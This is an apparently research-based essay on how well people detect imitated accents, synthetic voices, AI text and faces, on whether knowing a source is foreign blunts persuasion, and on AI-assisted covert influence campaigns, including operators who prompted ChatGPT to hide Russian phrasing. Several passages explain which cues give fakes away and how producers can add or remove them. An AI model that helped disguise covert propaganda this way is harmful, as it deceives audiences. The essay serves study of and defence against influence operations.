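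People do better within their own country if their answers are broad. In *Assessing the Specificity and Accuracy of Accent Judgments by Lay Listeners* (Braber, Smith and colleagues, 2022), 41 people from the UK heard ten-second clips of 12 British and Irish voices and wrote down where they thought each speaker came from. Answers that named only a country, such as Scotland, were right 81% of the time, while answers that named a city were right 10% of the time. Another 57 people, who heard longer clips and stronger accents, were right 94% and 31% of the time. Listeners chose how precise to be, so part of the gap may reflect which voices they found easy.

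Mistakes like these can do serious harm. Braber and colleagues describe the case of Nealon, a man with a distinctive Irish accent. A court convicted him of rape although several witnesses had described a Scottish accent, and he spent 16 years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him.

Listeners do best with accents that have well-known features. Montgomery, Vriesendorp and Walker (2025), in *Feature attention and accent recognition*, asked 98 people from Yorkshire and south-east England to identify where five women came from as each read a story aloud for over a minute. The women were from Leeds, Liverpool, Manchester, Newcastle and Sheffield, so guesses would be right 20% of the time. Listeners placed the Liverpool speaker correctly 93.5% of the time and the Newcastle speaker 80.4%, but did poorly on the other three. Yorkshire listeners did no better than south-eastern ones, even though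 Leeds and Sheffield are in Yorkshire.

The recordings did contain enough information to identify the city, since software had assigned the same Manchester, Leeds and Sheffield voices correctly in 87% to 100% of its attempts. Listeners mostly noticed a few well-known sounds. One typed "loochin for" to show how the Liverpool speaker pronounced "looking for". A person or program that gets those few sounds right may therefore convince most listeners.

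### Catching a faked accent

Listeners who can detect an imitated accent are a greater threat to a covert campaign than listeners who can place a genuine one. In *Evidence that cultural groups differ in their abilities to detect fake accents*, Goodman, Crema and colleagues (2024) recorded people from Belfast, Bristol, Dublin, Essex, Glasgow and north-east England, along with speakers of *received pronunciation*, the standard British accent, and asked them to imitate one another's accents. They mixed the most convincing imitations with an equal number of genuine clips, so guessing would give 50%. Listeners gave 12,290 answers and got 62.4% right. Those who spoke the accent naturally did better, with a likely accuracy of 62% to 73%, against 56% to 65% for everyone else.

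Accuracy of 62% is respectable for clips of about two seconds, but it would be a weak basis for suspicion. If listeners are equally accurate on real and imitated clips, they call 62% of impostors fake, but also 38% of genuine speakers. If 5% of speakers were impostors, only about 8% of the people such a listener suspected would be faking.

Newspapers reported the study, and readers around the world then took the test online. *Evidence that cultural groups differ in their abilities to detect fake accents* (Goodman and Foley, 2025), which has the same title as the first study, analysed 28,100 answers from 2,033 people, most of them in the United States. Overall accuracy fell to between 54% and 55%. People who spoke one of the tested accents were right 64% to 71% of the time and the others 50% to 57%, so an American who hears a fake Glaswegian accent may do little better than guessing.

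Listeners from Belfast, Dublin and Glasgow did best at spotting fake accents, while speakers of received pronunciation did no better than outsiders. Goodman and Foley suggest that local history has made people in those three cities care more about accents and so notice fakes. But local listeners heard only their own accent, so speakers of received pronunciation may have scored badly simply because theirs is the easiest to imitate. Anyone who follows British broadcasting has heard plenty of it, and a foreign service that wanted to sound British would probably choose it.

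Goodman, Caines and Foley (2023), in *Shibboleth*, simulated groups that use a sound as a mark of membership. The outcome over many generations depended most on how well insiders detected imitators. Voice software can improve within months, which gives insiders much less time to adapt.

### Language tests for asylum seekers

According to Hoskin's *Evolution and Dialect Perception* (2024), some governments have relied on language analysis in asylum decisions since the mid-1990s, when applicants cannot or will not prove their origin with documents. An interviewer records the applicant talking, and analysts judge how likely it is that the applicant speaks the variety they claim. Three of the five known agencies pair a trained linguist with a native speaker who has no linguistic training.

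Critics think untrained native speakers have simplistic ideas about which people speak which language or dialect, and underestimate how much speech varies within a place. Hoskin replies that native speakers were highly accurate in most tests with speakers of known origin and sometimes outperformed expert phoneticians, although the phoneticians did better in one test. Goodman and colleagues cite tests in which Syrians, with or without linguistic training, recognised authentic speakers about 90% to 100% of the time, while other judges correctly rejected impostors about 85% to 88% of the time. Those figures may not measure quite the same thing. But in the doctoral thesis *Shifting the Burden* (2022), Hoskin also found that Syrians were significantly more accurate than other Arabic speakers at identifying Syrian speakers.

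In Hoskin's 2024 experiment, 197 people judged whether each of ten speakers from northern England had a Yorkshire accent. Those born and raised in Yorkshire did best, which seems to conflict with the five-city test, where Yorkshire listeners had no advantage. The phonetician Francis Nolan has suggested that people are good at judging whether a speaker is one of their own, but much worse at sorting outsiders, or perhaps their own neighbours, into towns. This distinction may reconcile the two results.

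This is mildly encouraging for audiences, because a covert campaign aimed at Glaswegians has to sound local to them. But an asylum analyst hears a long sample of speech and has a specific claim to check, while someone scrolling through videos hears a few seconds and usually has no reason to wonder about the speaker.

### Accounts and articles without a voice

Many foreign-run accounts contain no speech, so readers have to judge them by photographs, phrasing and choice of topic. Researchers at Clemson University built *Spot the Troll*, an online quiz that has people judge whether social media profiles are genuine and explains the signs of a false one. Jeffrey Lees and colleagues tested it in 2023 with 2,847 Americans, some of whom took the quiz while others played a simple game. The quiz made people more accurate at judging accounts they had not seen before, but less confident in their own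 ability. Older people and Republicans were less accurate than others but gained just as much from the quiz.

The experiment could not show whether the skill lasts, because people judged the new accounts soon after the quiz. Lees and colleagues also found that 505 Twitter users who had posted their quiz results in autumn 2020 retweeted less afterwards. But people who share a quiz result about trolls are unusually interested in trolls, and some of them might have become more careful anyway. The quiz also teaches signs left by past operators, and new operators can read the same explanations.

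Local knowledge should be harder to fake than a profile picture. For *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News*, Schlippe, Wölfel and Mabokela (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a false version of each of ten true news stories about South Africa. Fifty-six South Africans and 33 people of other nationalities rated every story from 1 (definitely fake) to 5 (definitely true). The researchers measured each rating's distance from the correct answer as a share of the largest possible error.

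| Readers | Error on true stories | Error on false stories | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africans | 40% | 62% | 51% |
| Other nationalities | 52% | 55% | 53% |

Neither group did better than a reader who gave every story a 3, who would have had an error of 50%. Converted back into ratings, the errors show that South Africans gave the true stories about 3.4 on average and the false ones about 3.5, while the others gave them about 2.9 and 3.2. South Africans trusted both kinds of story more, which lowered their error on the true ones and raised it on the false ones. The sample was small and the researchers did not run significance tests, so the differences between the groups could be due to chance.

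South Africans said they relied more on what they knew about the topic, and the others relied more on writing style. Knowledge gave the South Africans no visible advantage, since they cited it in 15.5% of their correct judgements and 15.5% of their incorrect ones. One reason may be that the false stories kept real people and events. In one, the model kept a real police commissioner's accusations against senior officials and added anonymous insiders who blamed a personal grudge. Readers who recognised the names may have taken them as a sign that the story was true. Anyone who makes a false story by altering genuine local news can reuse the local references already in it.

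### Synthetic voices, text and faces

Recent tests suggest that people can mistake synthetic voices for human ones, and human voices for synthetic ones. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) studied *vishing*, or phone scams that seek information such as card numbers. Two American men recorded eight clips of scam calls, and a commercial program generated eight more from the same scripts. Twenty-two Americans labelled each clip as human or AI, or said they were unsure. The most common answer was "human" for six of the eight AI clips, and "AI" for five of the eight human ones.

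The listeners were right 37.5% of the time, but the researchers counted "unsure" as wrong, so the figure can't be compared directly with the 50% expected from guessing. In a separate analysis, listeners showed almost no ability to tell the two kinds of clip apart. The most common answer sometimes got only 45.5% of the votes. With so few voices and listeners, the exact figures may not generalise.

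Many listeners treated pauses, breathing and words like "um" as proof that a person was speaking. "He faltered in the speech at least once," one explained. But the researchers had written hesitations into every script, so both the software and the human readers produced them. Reading out somebody else's "um" may have made the human readers sound less natural. One listener called a human recording "monotone and too flawless". Listeners were often very confident about clips they got wrong. In the study by Braber and colleagues, by contrast, listeners' confidence rose with their accuracy.

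Readers of text make a similar mistake with emotion. In *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities*, Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner (2026) showed 252 people in the UK three medical questions from an online forum, each with an answer from a medical professional or from GPT-3.5. Guessing at random who wrote each answer would average 1.5 correct out of three. People who read about diabetes averaged 1.42, and those who read about back pain 2.02. Some participants were first trained to spot AI text, and about half had the condition or lived with someone who did, but neither the training nor the experience improved their scores.

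Readers thought the AI's answers about diabetes were warmer than its answers about back pain, which they found formal and generic. Twenty-nine people mentioned emotion in the diabetes answers, often as a reason to think a person had written them, while only one mentioned it in the back pain answers. One participant's advice for making an AI answer seem more human was to "lose the vagueness, waffle and arse-covering". There were only three questions on each condition, so the difference may come from those particular answers rather than from the illnesses.

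| Task | Who judged | Correct | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot an imitated accent (Goodman and colleagues) | People from the UK and Ireland | 62% | 50% |
| Spot an imitated accent (Goodman and Foley) | People who spoke none of the accents | 50% to 57% | 50% |
| Place a Liverpool voice among five cities (Montgomery and colleagues) | People from two English regions | 93.5% | 20% |
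| Tell AI advice on diabetes from a professional's (Shulman and colleagues) | People in the UK | 47% | 50% |
| Tell AI advice on back pain from a professional's (Shulman and colleagues) | People in the UK | 67% | 50% |

GPT-3.5 was already old when the health study appeared, and current models write far better, so readers would probably do worse today. The same caution applies to a study of pictures by Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, which used image generators available in 2024. In it, 50,444 people made 749,828 judgements about 450 AI images and 149 real photographs. Accuracy depended on how complex the scene was, how long people could look, the kinds of flaw in the image, and whether a person had picked out the best results.

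Two of those conditions favour a deceiver. The researchers chose their AI images from more than 3,000, and a campaign can likewise generate many faces and publish only those without flaws. It can also choose a simple picture. Kamali and colleagues review earlier work in which people could not distinguish AI portraits from real ones and often found the AI faces more trustworthy. In another study they cite, people judged white AI faces to be human more often than they did real white faces. A profile needs only one portrait, and viewers see it briefly at thumbnail size.

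### When producers add the sign on purpose

A rule such as "a voice that hesitates is human" works only while the makers of synthetic speech leave hesitations out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of human clips and 10% of synthetic clips contain a hesitation. In a test with equal numbers of each, a listener who labels every hesitating voice human and every fluent one AI is right 75% of the time. If producers then put hesitations in 90% of synthetic clips, the same listener is right 35% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

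A listener could instead treat hesitation as a sign of AI, but producers can remove hesitations as easily as they add them. Once a feature takes no effort to add or remove, listeners can infer from it only what producers currently believe listeners are looking for. Training people to look for particular flaws has the same problem. Shulman and colleagues taught participants to notice repetition and redundant wording, which a writer can remove by asking the model to rewrite the answer.

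Real people can also fail tests based on how a voice sounds. Someone who reads smoothly from a script, or whose voice is naturally flat, fails a test that treats faltering as proof of humanity. A native speaker with an unusual accent can fail a test of whether she is local, as the woman with foreign accent syndrome did. These speakers can't easily change how they sound, but software can change its output at once, so over time the tests catch fewer fakes while the same honest people keep failing them.

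People can also exploit this suspicion. Kamali and colleagues mention a politician who wrongly claimed that an authentic photograph of his opponent was AI-generated.

### Looking for fakes

In all the tests of imitated accents and synthetic media above, participants are told to look for fakes, and in most, about half the examples are fake. Ordinary viewers get no such prompt, and the American email readers described earlier hardly allowed for the possibility of AI when nobody mentioned it. Viewers who aren't looking for synthetic presenters will probably notice fewer of them than participants in experiments do.

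Someone answering an ordinary phone call will probably mistake fewer real people for AI than the study's participants did. The participants were told that many of the clips were fake, which encouraged them to find fault with genuine ones, so the five human recordings that listeners mostly took for AI may exaggerate how often this happens on ordinary calls. That could change as people hear more about synthetic voices. If they become as suspicious as the participants without becoming more accurate, they will mistrust more real callers, and because most callers are real, most of their mistakes will be of that kind.

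The experiments also remove help that people have outside the laboratory. A viewer can check what else an account has posted, and a commenter who notices a wrong word can warn everyone who reads the replies. A large enough audience is likely to include someone who is good at judging speakers, even if the average person is not. But other commenters will be just as sure that genuine speakers are fake, and readers have to decide whom to believe.

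Researchers have also largely tested accents and synthetic speech separately. Goodman and colleagues asked locals to judge human imitators, and Bhatti and colleagues played synthetic speech in standard American voices to American listeners. A covert campaign would more likely play a synthetic Glaswegian voice to people from Glasgow. Locals caught human imitators somewhat more often than they would have by chance, but the imitators were amateurs with a couple of attempts at each sentence. Software trained on many hours of Glaswegian speech might leave locals much less to notice.

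## Whether knowing the source is foreign weakens persuasion

Noticing or being told that a speaker is foreign protects viewers only if it changes how they respond to the message. Researchers have tested whether it does by naming the source to some people and withholding it from others.

In *Demonizing the enemy*, Fisher (2020) gave Americans an article from RT, Russia's state-funded international television network, that criticised the Ukrainian government. He varied whether readers knew the source and whether they knew the network's aims. Reading about human rights violations in Ukraine lowered their opinion of the country, and knowing that the article came from RT did not reduce the effect.

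Some readers responded differently from the average. A description of RT's intentions did seem to make the article less persuasive to people with more political awareness. But readers who knew little about Ukraine tended to think worse of the country when they were told more about the network. Fisher ran the survey in October 2016, when few Americans were thinking about Ukraine, and readers who have heard no other account of a country have little to weigh against the one they are reading.

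The readers may not have made a mistake. Someone who suspects RT's motives can still believe the abuses happened, and her opinion of Ukraine then falls no matter who the publisher is.

*Foreign Anti-Mainstream Propaganda and Democratic Publics* (Mader, Marinov and Schoen, 2022) reports eight experiments within one survey of 2,303 voters in Germany. On foreign and domestic issues, respondents saw either a pro-Kremlin account or the usual Western one, with or without the sender's name. The researchers expected a foreign sender to have more standing on foreign policy than on German domestic affairs, and found some evidence that foreigners have a harder time changing opinions on domestic issues. Overall, naming the source made only a modest difference, and revealing that the source was Russian was not generally an effective defence.

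The Kremlin's messages had small effects to begin with, so naming the source could not reduce them much. They worked mainly on people who distrusted the government, believed conspiracy theories or paid little attention to politics. Some of these people probably don't take a Russian source as a warning.

### One chatbot with two nationalities

In *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst varied only the stated origin of a chatbot. In April 2026, they had 403 American adults debate it. Some read that it was DiscoveryAI, from an American company, and others that it was ZhengheAI, from a Chinese one. Both were OpenAI's GPT-4o, instructed to argue against whatever the participant believed. The topic was either government surveillance for national security or whether social media makes people stupid. Each participant wrote three replies and rated their agreement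 with a statement on the topic from 0 to 100 before and after the debate.

On average, people moved about ten points towards the chatbot's side, from 25.4 to 35.8 (Cohen's *d* = 0.59). The chatbot's stated nationality had no detectable effect on how far they moved, although it had affected their trust beforehand. Participants rated the "Chinese" model lower on qualities such as honesty and caring about users (*d* = 0.26), but the same on competence. They didn't argue with it more fiercely either. Only ten of the 1,209 replies disparaged the chatbot or its origin, six in the "Chinese" group and four in the "American" one.

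A small study can easily miss a real difference, so failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists. Liu and colleagues therefore ran an *equivalence test*, which measures how unlikely the data would be if a difference of a chosen size existed. They chose 0.28, the smallest difference their study could reliably detect. If the label had made that much difference, they would have seen a gap as close to zero as theirs less than 4% of the time.

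They also calculated a *Bayes factor*, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data were about twelve times as likely if the label made no difference as if it made some. This ratio works like the diagnostic value of an accent, so someone who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now be about 92% sure that the label made no difference. But the ratio depends on which differences count as plausible, and the approximation that Liu and colleagues used allows for large ones, which favors the hypothesis of no difference.

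These results are good evidence against a large effect, but they don't rule out a moderate one. An effect of 0.28 is roughly five points on the 100-point scale, or half of the average shift. A label that cut the chatbot's influence by a quarter would have passed the equivalence test. For the surveillance topic alone, that test was inconclusive, and the Bayes factor was only 3.5, which would raise someone's confidence that the label has no effect from 50% to about 78%.

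The study also had no group that answered twice without a debate in between. The researchers defined each person's starting position as the side opposite the chatbot's, so some people would probably have moved towards the chatbot's side anyway, because answers vary from one occasion to the next. This drift should be the same for both labels, but if it accounts for part of the ten-point shift, a five-point difference would be more than half of the chatbot's actual effect.

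A smaller worry is that Liu and colleagues excluded 40 people who could not remember the chatbot's name or country. Everyone in the analysis therefore knew the supposed origin, but the remaining groups were uneven, with 222 people in the "Chinese" group and 181 in the "American" one. If this is because more people forgot the American label, the exclusions could have made the groups differ in other ways too.

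The choice of subject probably matters more than any of this. China gains nothing obvious if an American changes her mind about whether social media makes people stupid, so participants had no particular reason to suspect an argument labeled Chinese. Liu and colleagues say a foreign label might matter more for arguments about Taiwan or trade. They also contrast their result with an experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison, in which chatbots were less persuasive when people saw them as politically biased. An American can infer from a partisan label which way an argument is likely to be slanted, but may not be able to infer this from the label "Chinese", at least on these subjects.

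### Influencers and state broadcasters

Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026), in *Foreign influencer operations*, tried to reproduce a more common way of encountering foreign propaganda than debating a chatbot for a survey. They built a copy of TikTok and had more than 8,500 Americans use it for four minutes. A fifth had to watch whatever came up, while the rest could scroll past videos as they would on the real app. Participants saw real videos from Chinese state media, real videos from influencers who portray China favourably, or, for comparison, videos unrelated to China.

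Influencer videos raised favourability towards China by 0.21 points on a four-point scale among people who could scroll, and by 0.17 among those who could not. These gains are roughly 6% to 7% of the scale's range. State media videos lowered favourability by 0.09 in both groups, although the result is less certain for those who could not scroll, because that group was smaller. Viewers of state media also felt more upset and less inspired. Neither kind of video affected whether people signed a petition condemning the Chinese government over the Tiananmen incident, the only political action in the study.

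The experiment can't establish that people discount a foreign government's broadcaster and believe an independent enthusiast, because the two posted different content. The influencers mostly showed modern cities, electric cars and fast trains. State media also showed officials attacking American tariffs and Chinese troops marching in Moscow. An American might dislike the state media videos whoever posted them.

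Incerti and colleagues cite earlier research in 19 countries in which watching CGTN, China's international state broadcaster, improved attitudes towards China. If state media can persuade viewers in one experiment and repel them in another, the choice of clips probably explains much of the difference. But the state media clip with the most negative estimate showed a policeman trying to control monkeys on a rural road, which has no obvious hostile message. Viewers may have been reacting to the outlet, or their reactions to other clips in the feed may have carried over, a problem the researchers warn about.

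Chinese influencers were about as persuasive as American and European ones, with no significant difference by nationality. All participants had agreed beforehand that they might see content from the Chinese government, but the notice didn't specify which videos. Someone watching a British man admire a skyline could easily have assumed the notice referred to other videos.

It is also unclear whom these influencers act for. The researchers estimated that the typical pro-China influencer could earn $400 to $800 a month from TikTok views alone, and they couldn't observe any payments from the Chinese state. An American who praises Shenzhen because the videos pay well has no foreign origin to reveal, so disclosing where she comes from would give viewers no reason for caution.

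### When a foreign voice persuades

McNamee and Liang, in *How Useful is a Useful Idiot*, came closer to separating the speaker from the message. About 4,800 people in the United States and mainland China watched videos in which either American or Chinese speakers praised China's political model and the freedom and safety they felt there. Americans were more influenced by a fellow American, but Chinese viewers were no more persuaded by foreigners than by Chinese speakers.

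This conflicts with the TikTok result, and the subject matter may explain why. Viewers can see a skyline in the footage, so it matters little who filmed it, but they can't see whether people in China feel free. A Chinese speaker may not be free to say that they don't, while an American has no such obvious constraint. McNamee and Liang also varied the speaker deliberately, whereas Incerti and colleagues compared videos that already differed in other ways. McNamee and Liang's result is therefore the better guide to the effect of a speaker's nationality alone, at least for claims that viewers have to take on trust. A synthetic presenter with an American face and voice would presumably have the same advantage if viewers took it for a real person.

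Sometimes people listen to foreigners because they are foreign. Hayes and Guardino (2013), in *When Foreign Voices Persuade*, studied American opinion before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when leading American politicians offered little criticism of the plan. Most of the opposing arguments in the news came from foreign governments and international organisations, and they found that these arguments influenced Democrats and independents. Many of these people were already uneasy about going to war without allies. One man in an Atlanta barbershop told ABC News that he would rather leave the decision to the United Nations than to President Bush. For voters like him, a foreign objection was evidence that the United States might lack allies. The research relied on news coverage and opinion surveys from a real crisis, so it can't isolate the effect of the speakers' nationality as an experiment can.

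Audiences also respond to foreigners as individuals. In January 2011 an online survey of Canadian students tested the influence of the German chancellor Angela Merkel and the British prime minister David Cameron. Students with a good impression of a leader moved towards that leader's position, and those with a strongly negative impression moved away from it.

*Has Trump Damaged the U.S. Image Abroad* reports a similar experiment in Japan, with messages about American policy. Attributing a message to Donald Trump made people think worse of the United States, but whether the policy was cooperative mattered more. His name substantially hurt their opinion of the country only when the policy was uncooperative. So a disliked foreign speaker may weaken a message only slightly if the audience welcomes what he is offering.

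Friendliness to the home government can also make a foreign source more credible. In *Internationalized Propaganda*, a Duke University thesis, both strong and weak nationalists found propaganda with a foreign source more credible when the source came from a country that supported the regime. If they had judged the source by its motives, they should have been warier, because praise from a friendly country is weaker evidence than praise from a critical one.

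### When foreign backing does damage

The clearest evidence that foreign involvement puts people off comes from research on protest movements. In *Muddying the Waters*, Chow and Levin (2024) asked Americans and Canadians about an imagined environmental protest, such as one against an oil pipeline. Respondents who read credible accusations that a foreign power was helping the protesters supported the protest less and were more willing to back harsh measures against it. It made no difference which country was accused or what kind of help it gave. The most environmentally minded respondents were among the most critical.

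Fisher's readers, by contrast, hardly reacted to learning that a foreign state had paid for what they were reading. One likely reason is that they were judging Ukraine, and the alleged abuses would be just as bad whoever reported them, whereas Chow and Levin's respondents were judging the protesters themselves. Much of a protest's force comes from the sense that ordinary people care enough to turn up, and foreign help casts doubt on that. Respondents did think the protesters were less committed to their stated aims when they had foreign help.

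The help in Chow and Levin's scenario was also secret, and some of the anger may have been about the concealment. If so, an influence operation that invents local campaigners takes a bigger risk than one that publishes slanted news under a false name. The first kind gains more from sounding local because its speakers' sincerity is part of the argument, but it probably also loses more if somebody finds out.

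### Before and after people start watching

Learning that a source is foreign can affect how much people trust it, whether they watch or share its posts, and whether it persuades them. These effects don't always occur together.

| Outcome | Evidence that foreign origin matters | Evidence that it matters little |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the source | People thought a "Chinese" chatbot less caring and honest (Liu and colleagues) | They thought it equally competent |
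| Watching, liking or sharing | Influencers' videos reach more people on TikTok than state media's (Incerti and colleagues) | In the copied app, people watched both about equally |
| Change of opinion | Americans moved more for an American speaker (McNamee and Liang) | Knowing the source did not weaken an RT article (Fisher) |

The accent experiments found a similar split. Italian listeners thought less of foreign speakers than of native ones but believed trivia from both about equally. Researchers who ask only about trust will therefore tend to overestimate how well people resist foreign messages.

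One reading of these findings is that origin hardly matters once people engage, because someone following an argument or looking at a train has something better to judge than the speaker's nationality. *Authoritarian Propaganda is Effective Across Political Contexts and Audiences*, a 2026 conference summary, supports this reading. It pools data from a wider set of earlier experiments on propaganda by authoritarian states and reports similar effects on a wide range of audiences.

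Experiments on whether knowing the source is foreign weakens persuasion usually show everyone the propaganda, but outside the laboratory people can ignore it. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 people come across a clip, and 300 watch it if the speaker sounds local but only 200 if she sounds foreign. If viewers are equally persuaded in both cases, the foreign accent cuts the clip's influence by a third. An experiment that made everyone watch would find that the accent had no effect.

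There is some evidence for this kind of protection. In other research that Incerti and colleagues cite, few people chose to watch CGTN, and those who did already liked China. The people it persuaded most were the least likely to choose it, so avoiding the channel protected them more than any scepticism they would have felt while watching. Some of them may have avoided CGTN because it looked dull rather than because it was Chinese.

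Origin can also affect what people pass on. The RAND report *Russian Propaganda Hits its Mark* describes an experiment in which Americans saw real Russian propaganda. Labelling its source made people with certain news habits less willing to "like" it. A "like" is public, so people may hold back from endorsing a Russian post even if they agree with it. That would limit how far the post spreads without changing the mind of anyone who has seen it.

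A scrolling feed removes much of the protection that comes from choosing what to watch. Television viewers have to pick a foreign channel, whereas a TikTok clip starts playing before they know who made it. In the copied app, people watched on average 28% of each influencer video and 27% of each state media video, compared with 20% of the entertainment clips. These watch times gave no sign that viewers were avoiding the Chinese state. On the real TikTok, about 10% of the influencers' videos had at least 2.5 million views, against about 5% of state media's. But the influencers also made livelier videos, so viewers' feelings about the source may explain little of that gap.

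I think the evidence suggests that foreign origin matters mostly when people decide what to watch and whom to associate with. Once they are watching, it has a clear effect mainly when the message depends on the speaker's word or sincerity. If so, origin cues have protected audiences less than people worried about fakes assume, but a campaign that removes them still gains viewers who would otherwise have stayed away.

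The effect also depends on how people learn where a source comes from. In *State media warning labels can counteract the effects of foreign disinformation*, Nassetta and Gross (2020) found that labels on RT's videos reduced the effect of election misinformation, but only when the platform placed them prominently. An accent is hard to miss because listeners hear it throughout the speech.

Any protection people get from knowing a source is foreign may not last. In 1951 the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students articles attributed either to trusted sources or to distrusted ones, such as the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. The trusted sources changed more minds at first, but the difference had disappeared four weeks later, apparently because readers remembered the arguments better than where they came from. Later researchers found this *sleeper effect* only under certain conditions.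 Both Liu et al. and Incerti et al. measured opinions within minutes, so their studies can't show whether viewers who discount a foreign speaker today will still do so next month.

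## Covert campaigns that used AI to sound local

Late in 2022, analysts at Graphika, a company that tracks influence operations, found two videos from a news outlet called Wolf News. A male and a female presenter appeared on screen, and a robotic English voiceover promoted the interests of the Chinese Communist Party. One script attacked the US government's "empty rhetoric" on gun violence, and the other stressed the importance of US-China cooperation. The accounts sharing the videos belonged to Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese network that Graphika had been exposing since 2019.

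Graphika's analysts at first took the presenters for paid actors, according to *Deepfake It Till You Make It*. A reverse image search, which looks for other copies of a picture, then led them to the same two faces in marketing videos in several languages, including Arabic and Romanian. In an advert for a freight broker, the male presenter introduced himself as an avatar. Both presenters came from the catalogue of Synthesia, a British company that sold subscriptions from $30 a month and said it did not tolerate political content.

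Synthesia's software supplied the faces for Wolf News, but the voices sounded mechanical and the scripts had grammatical errors throughout. No video drew more than 300 views. Viewers might not have guessed that the videos came from China, but few Americans would have mistaken Wolf News for an American station.

DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank, worked with the BBC's verification team to investigate thousands of TikTok videos in seven languages that accused Ukraine's leaders of corruption. According to DFRLab's *AI tools usage for disinformation in the war in Ukraine* (2024), AI narration in neutral accents helped the videos' Russian producers avoid identification.

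Another Russian campaign used both human and AI voices. Recorded Future's *“Operation Undercut” Shows Multifaceted Nature of SDA's Influence Operations* (2024) attributes more than 500 accounts to the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company. Ukrainska Pravda (2024) reported that the campaign's human readers had a noticeable Russian accent, while its AI voices had no foreign accent in languages including English, German, French and Polish. AI removed a cue that listeners would have noticed, but Recorded Future found very little engagement with the campaign as a whole.

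### Hiding Russian phrasing

In August 2026, OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that very likely came from Russia. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), the operators wrote their prompts in Russian and told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clues that they were Russian. They connected through VPNs, which disguise a user's location, because OpenAI does not allow access from Russia. They generated comments, mostly in English, and posted them on Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn.

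Many of the posts promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with a street address in Israel. The institute published a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia and disparaged Western countries, and it claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI checked 36 articles listed under experts' names and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet, some with the wrong author. An article on migration policy listed an Australian professor of food science as its author.

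In *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, Brandt found that the institute's list included at least three current or former experts from her own organisation, the Council on Foreign Relations. None of them had heard of the institute. Its website also claimed UNICEF as a partner, which UNICEF denied. Meta, which removed related accounts from Facebook and Instagram, said the operators had also tried to place fabricated papers by invented authors on real academic websites. Readers who cannot tell where an unfamiliar institute comes from may rely on the famous names attached to it, which anyone can copy.

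Brandt writes that AI let the operators work in several languages without the mistakes that used to give campaigns away. That may be true of the posts ChatGPT wrote, but other material still contained mistakes. An article on the institute's website, which OpenAI's models had not generated, referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". Germans call that alliance of socialists, liberals and greens the traffic-light coalition, after the parties' colours, and *svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages. A Telegram channel posing as an American outlet promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". The operators could have asked ChatGPT to correct both phrases, so the mistakes were due to carelessness rather than a limit of the tools.

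The institute's claim to be Israeli may be partly true. OpenAI found signs that a few real people in Israel had represented it at conferences and in article submissions, but could not establish how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Meta reported removing 35 accounts run from Iran. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) describes accounts that posed as ordinary Americans and shared memes against Republicans. Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas* (2026), a campaign group's summary, adds that the operators posed as activists, students and graphic designers in Washington, San Diego and Atlanta. Because memes don't reveal an accent, a home city and a plausible job may be enough to make the person posting them look local.

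### An avatar that changed her accent

The New York Times began tracking AI-generated supporters of Donald Trump on TikTok in January 2026 and found at least 304 accounts. Tiffany Hsu's April article on them also ran in The Star as *Hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars emerge on social media*. Most of the accounts were presented as belonging to people in various US states. Trump reposted content from one account, whose platinum-blonde avatar made unfounded claims about California's governor. The avatar spoke with a heavy foreign accent in its first two posts, on 15 January, and with an American accent the next day.

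Many accounts still had misspelled or ungrammatical captions, which called Trump their favourite "presidont" and said they were "sharing you the truth". Viewers could hear fluent American English in a video whose caption a fluent American was unlikely to have written. Perhaps the operators generated the videos with AI and typed the captions themselves.

Nobody has established who ran the accounts. Experts told the New York Times that the accounts could belong to a hired content farm, a foreign influence operation or an experiment. TikTok reviewed all 304 and reported "zero indication of covert influence operations", concluding that spammers had set them up to attract engagement. The foreign accent fits any of these explanations. A spammer abroad may not be working for any government, so viewers who noticed the accent might have identified the right country but misjudged the motive.

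Zuhair Lakhani, whose company Doublespeed sells synthetic influencers to advertisers, estimated that each post cost $1 to $3. One account the newspaper followed had posted 37 videos, which would have cost $37 to $111 at that price. Its avatar changed appearance six times across them, going from brown hair to blonde and from brown eyes to blue. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff of Purdue University suggested that the operators of some accounts might be making such small changes to reach particular audiences. Researchers said that, judging by the comments, many users took the avatars for real people.

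A Polish case shows how people can read too much into the remaining flaws. In December 2025 a TikTok account called "Prawilne Polki" posted videos of attractive young women in T-shirts who argued for "Polexit", Poland's departure from the European Union. Galka Reczko (2025) reported that none of the women existed. The government spokesman Adam Szłapka said there was "no doubt" that this was Russian disinformation, and noted that some of the spoken text contained Russian syntax (Notes from Poland, *Poland calls for EU action against AI-generated TikTok videos calling for Polexit*, 2025). Russian syntax suggests that a Russian speaker wrote the script or that software translated it from Russian, but it doesn't reveal who paid for the script, and a Russian speaker living in Poland could have written it. The deputy digital affairs minister was more careful, saying that the scale of the videos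 "may suggest" an organised campaign.

### How many people saw them

Several AI campaigns have drawn far more views than Wolf News did. Polskie Radio gave figures for the Polexit videos. Euromaidan Press' *Russia is building fake Ukrainians* (2026) describes AI-generated soldiers, rabbis and other authority figures on Ukrainian social media, including a May 2026 video with the message that soldiers were dying so politicians could buy villas. *Cheap Tricks*, a Graphika report by Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025), discusses Shadow Play, a network of at least 30 pro-China YouTube channels with AI voiceovers.

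| Campaign | Reported reach | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
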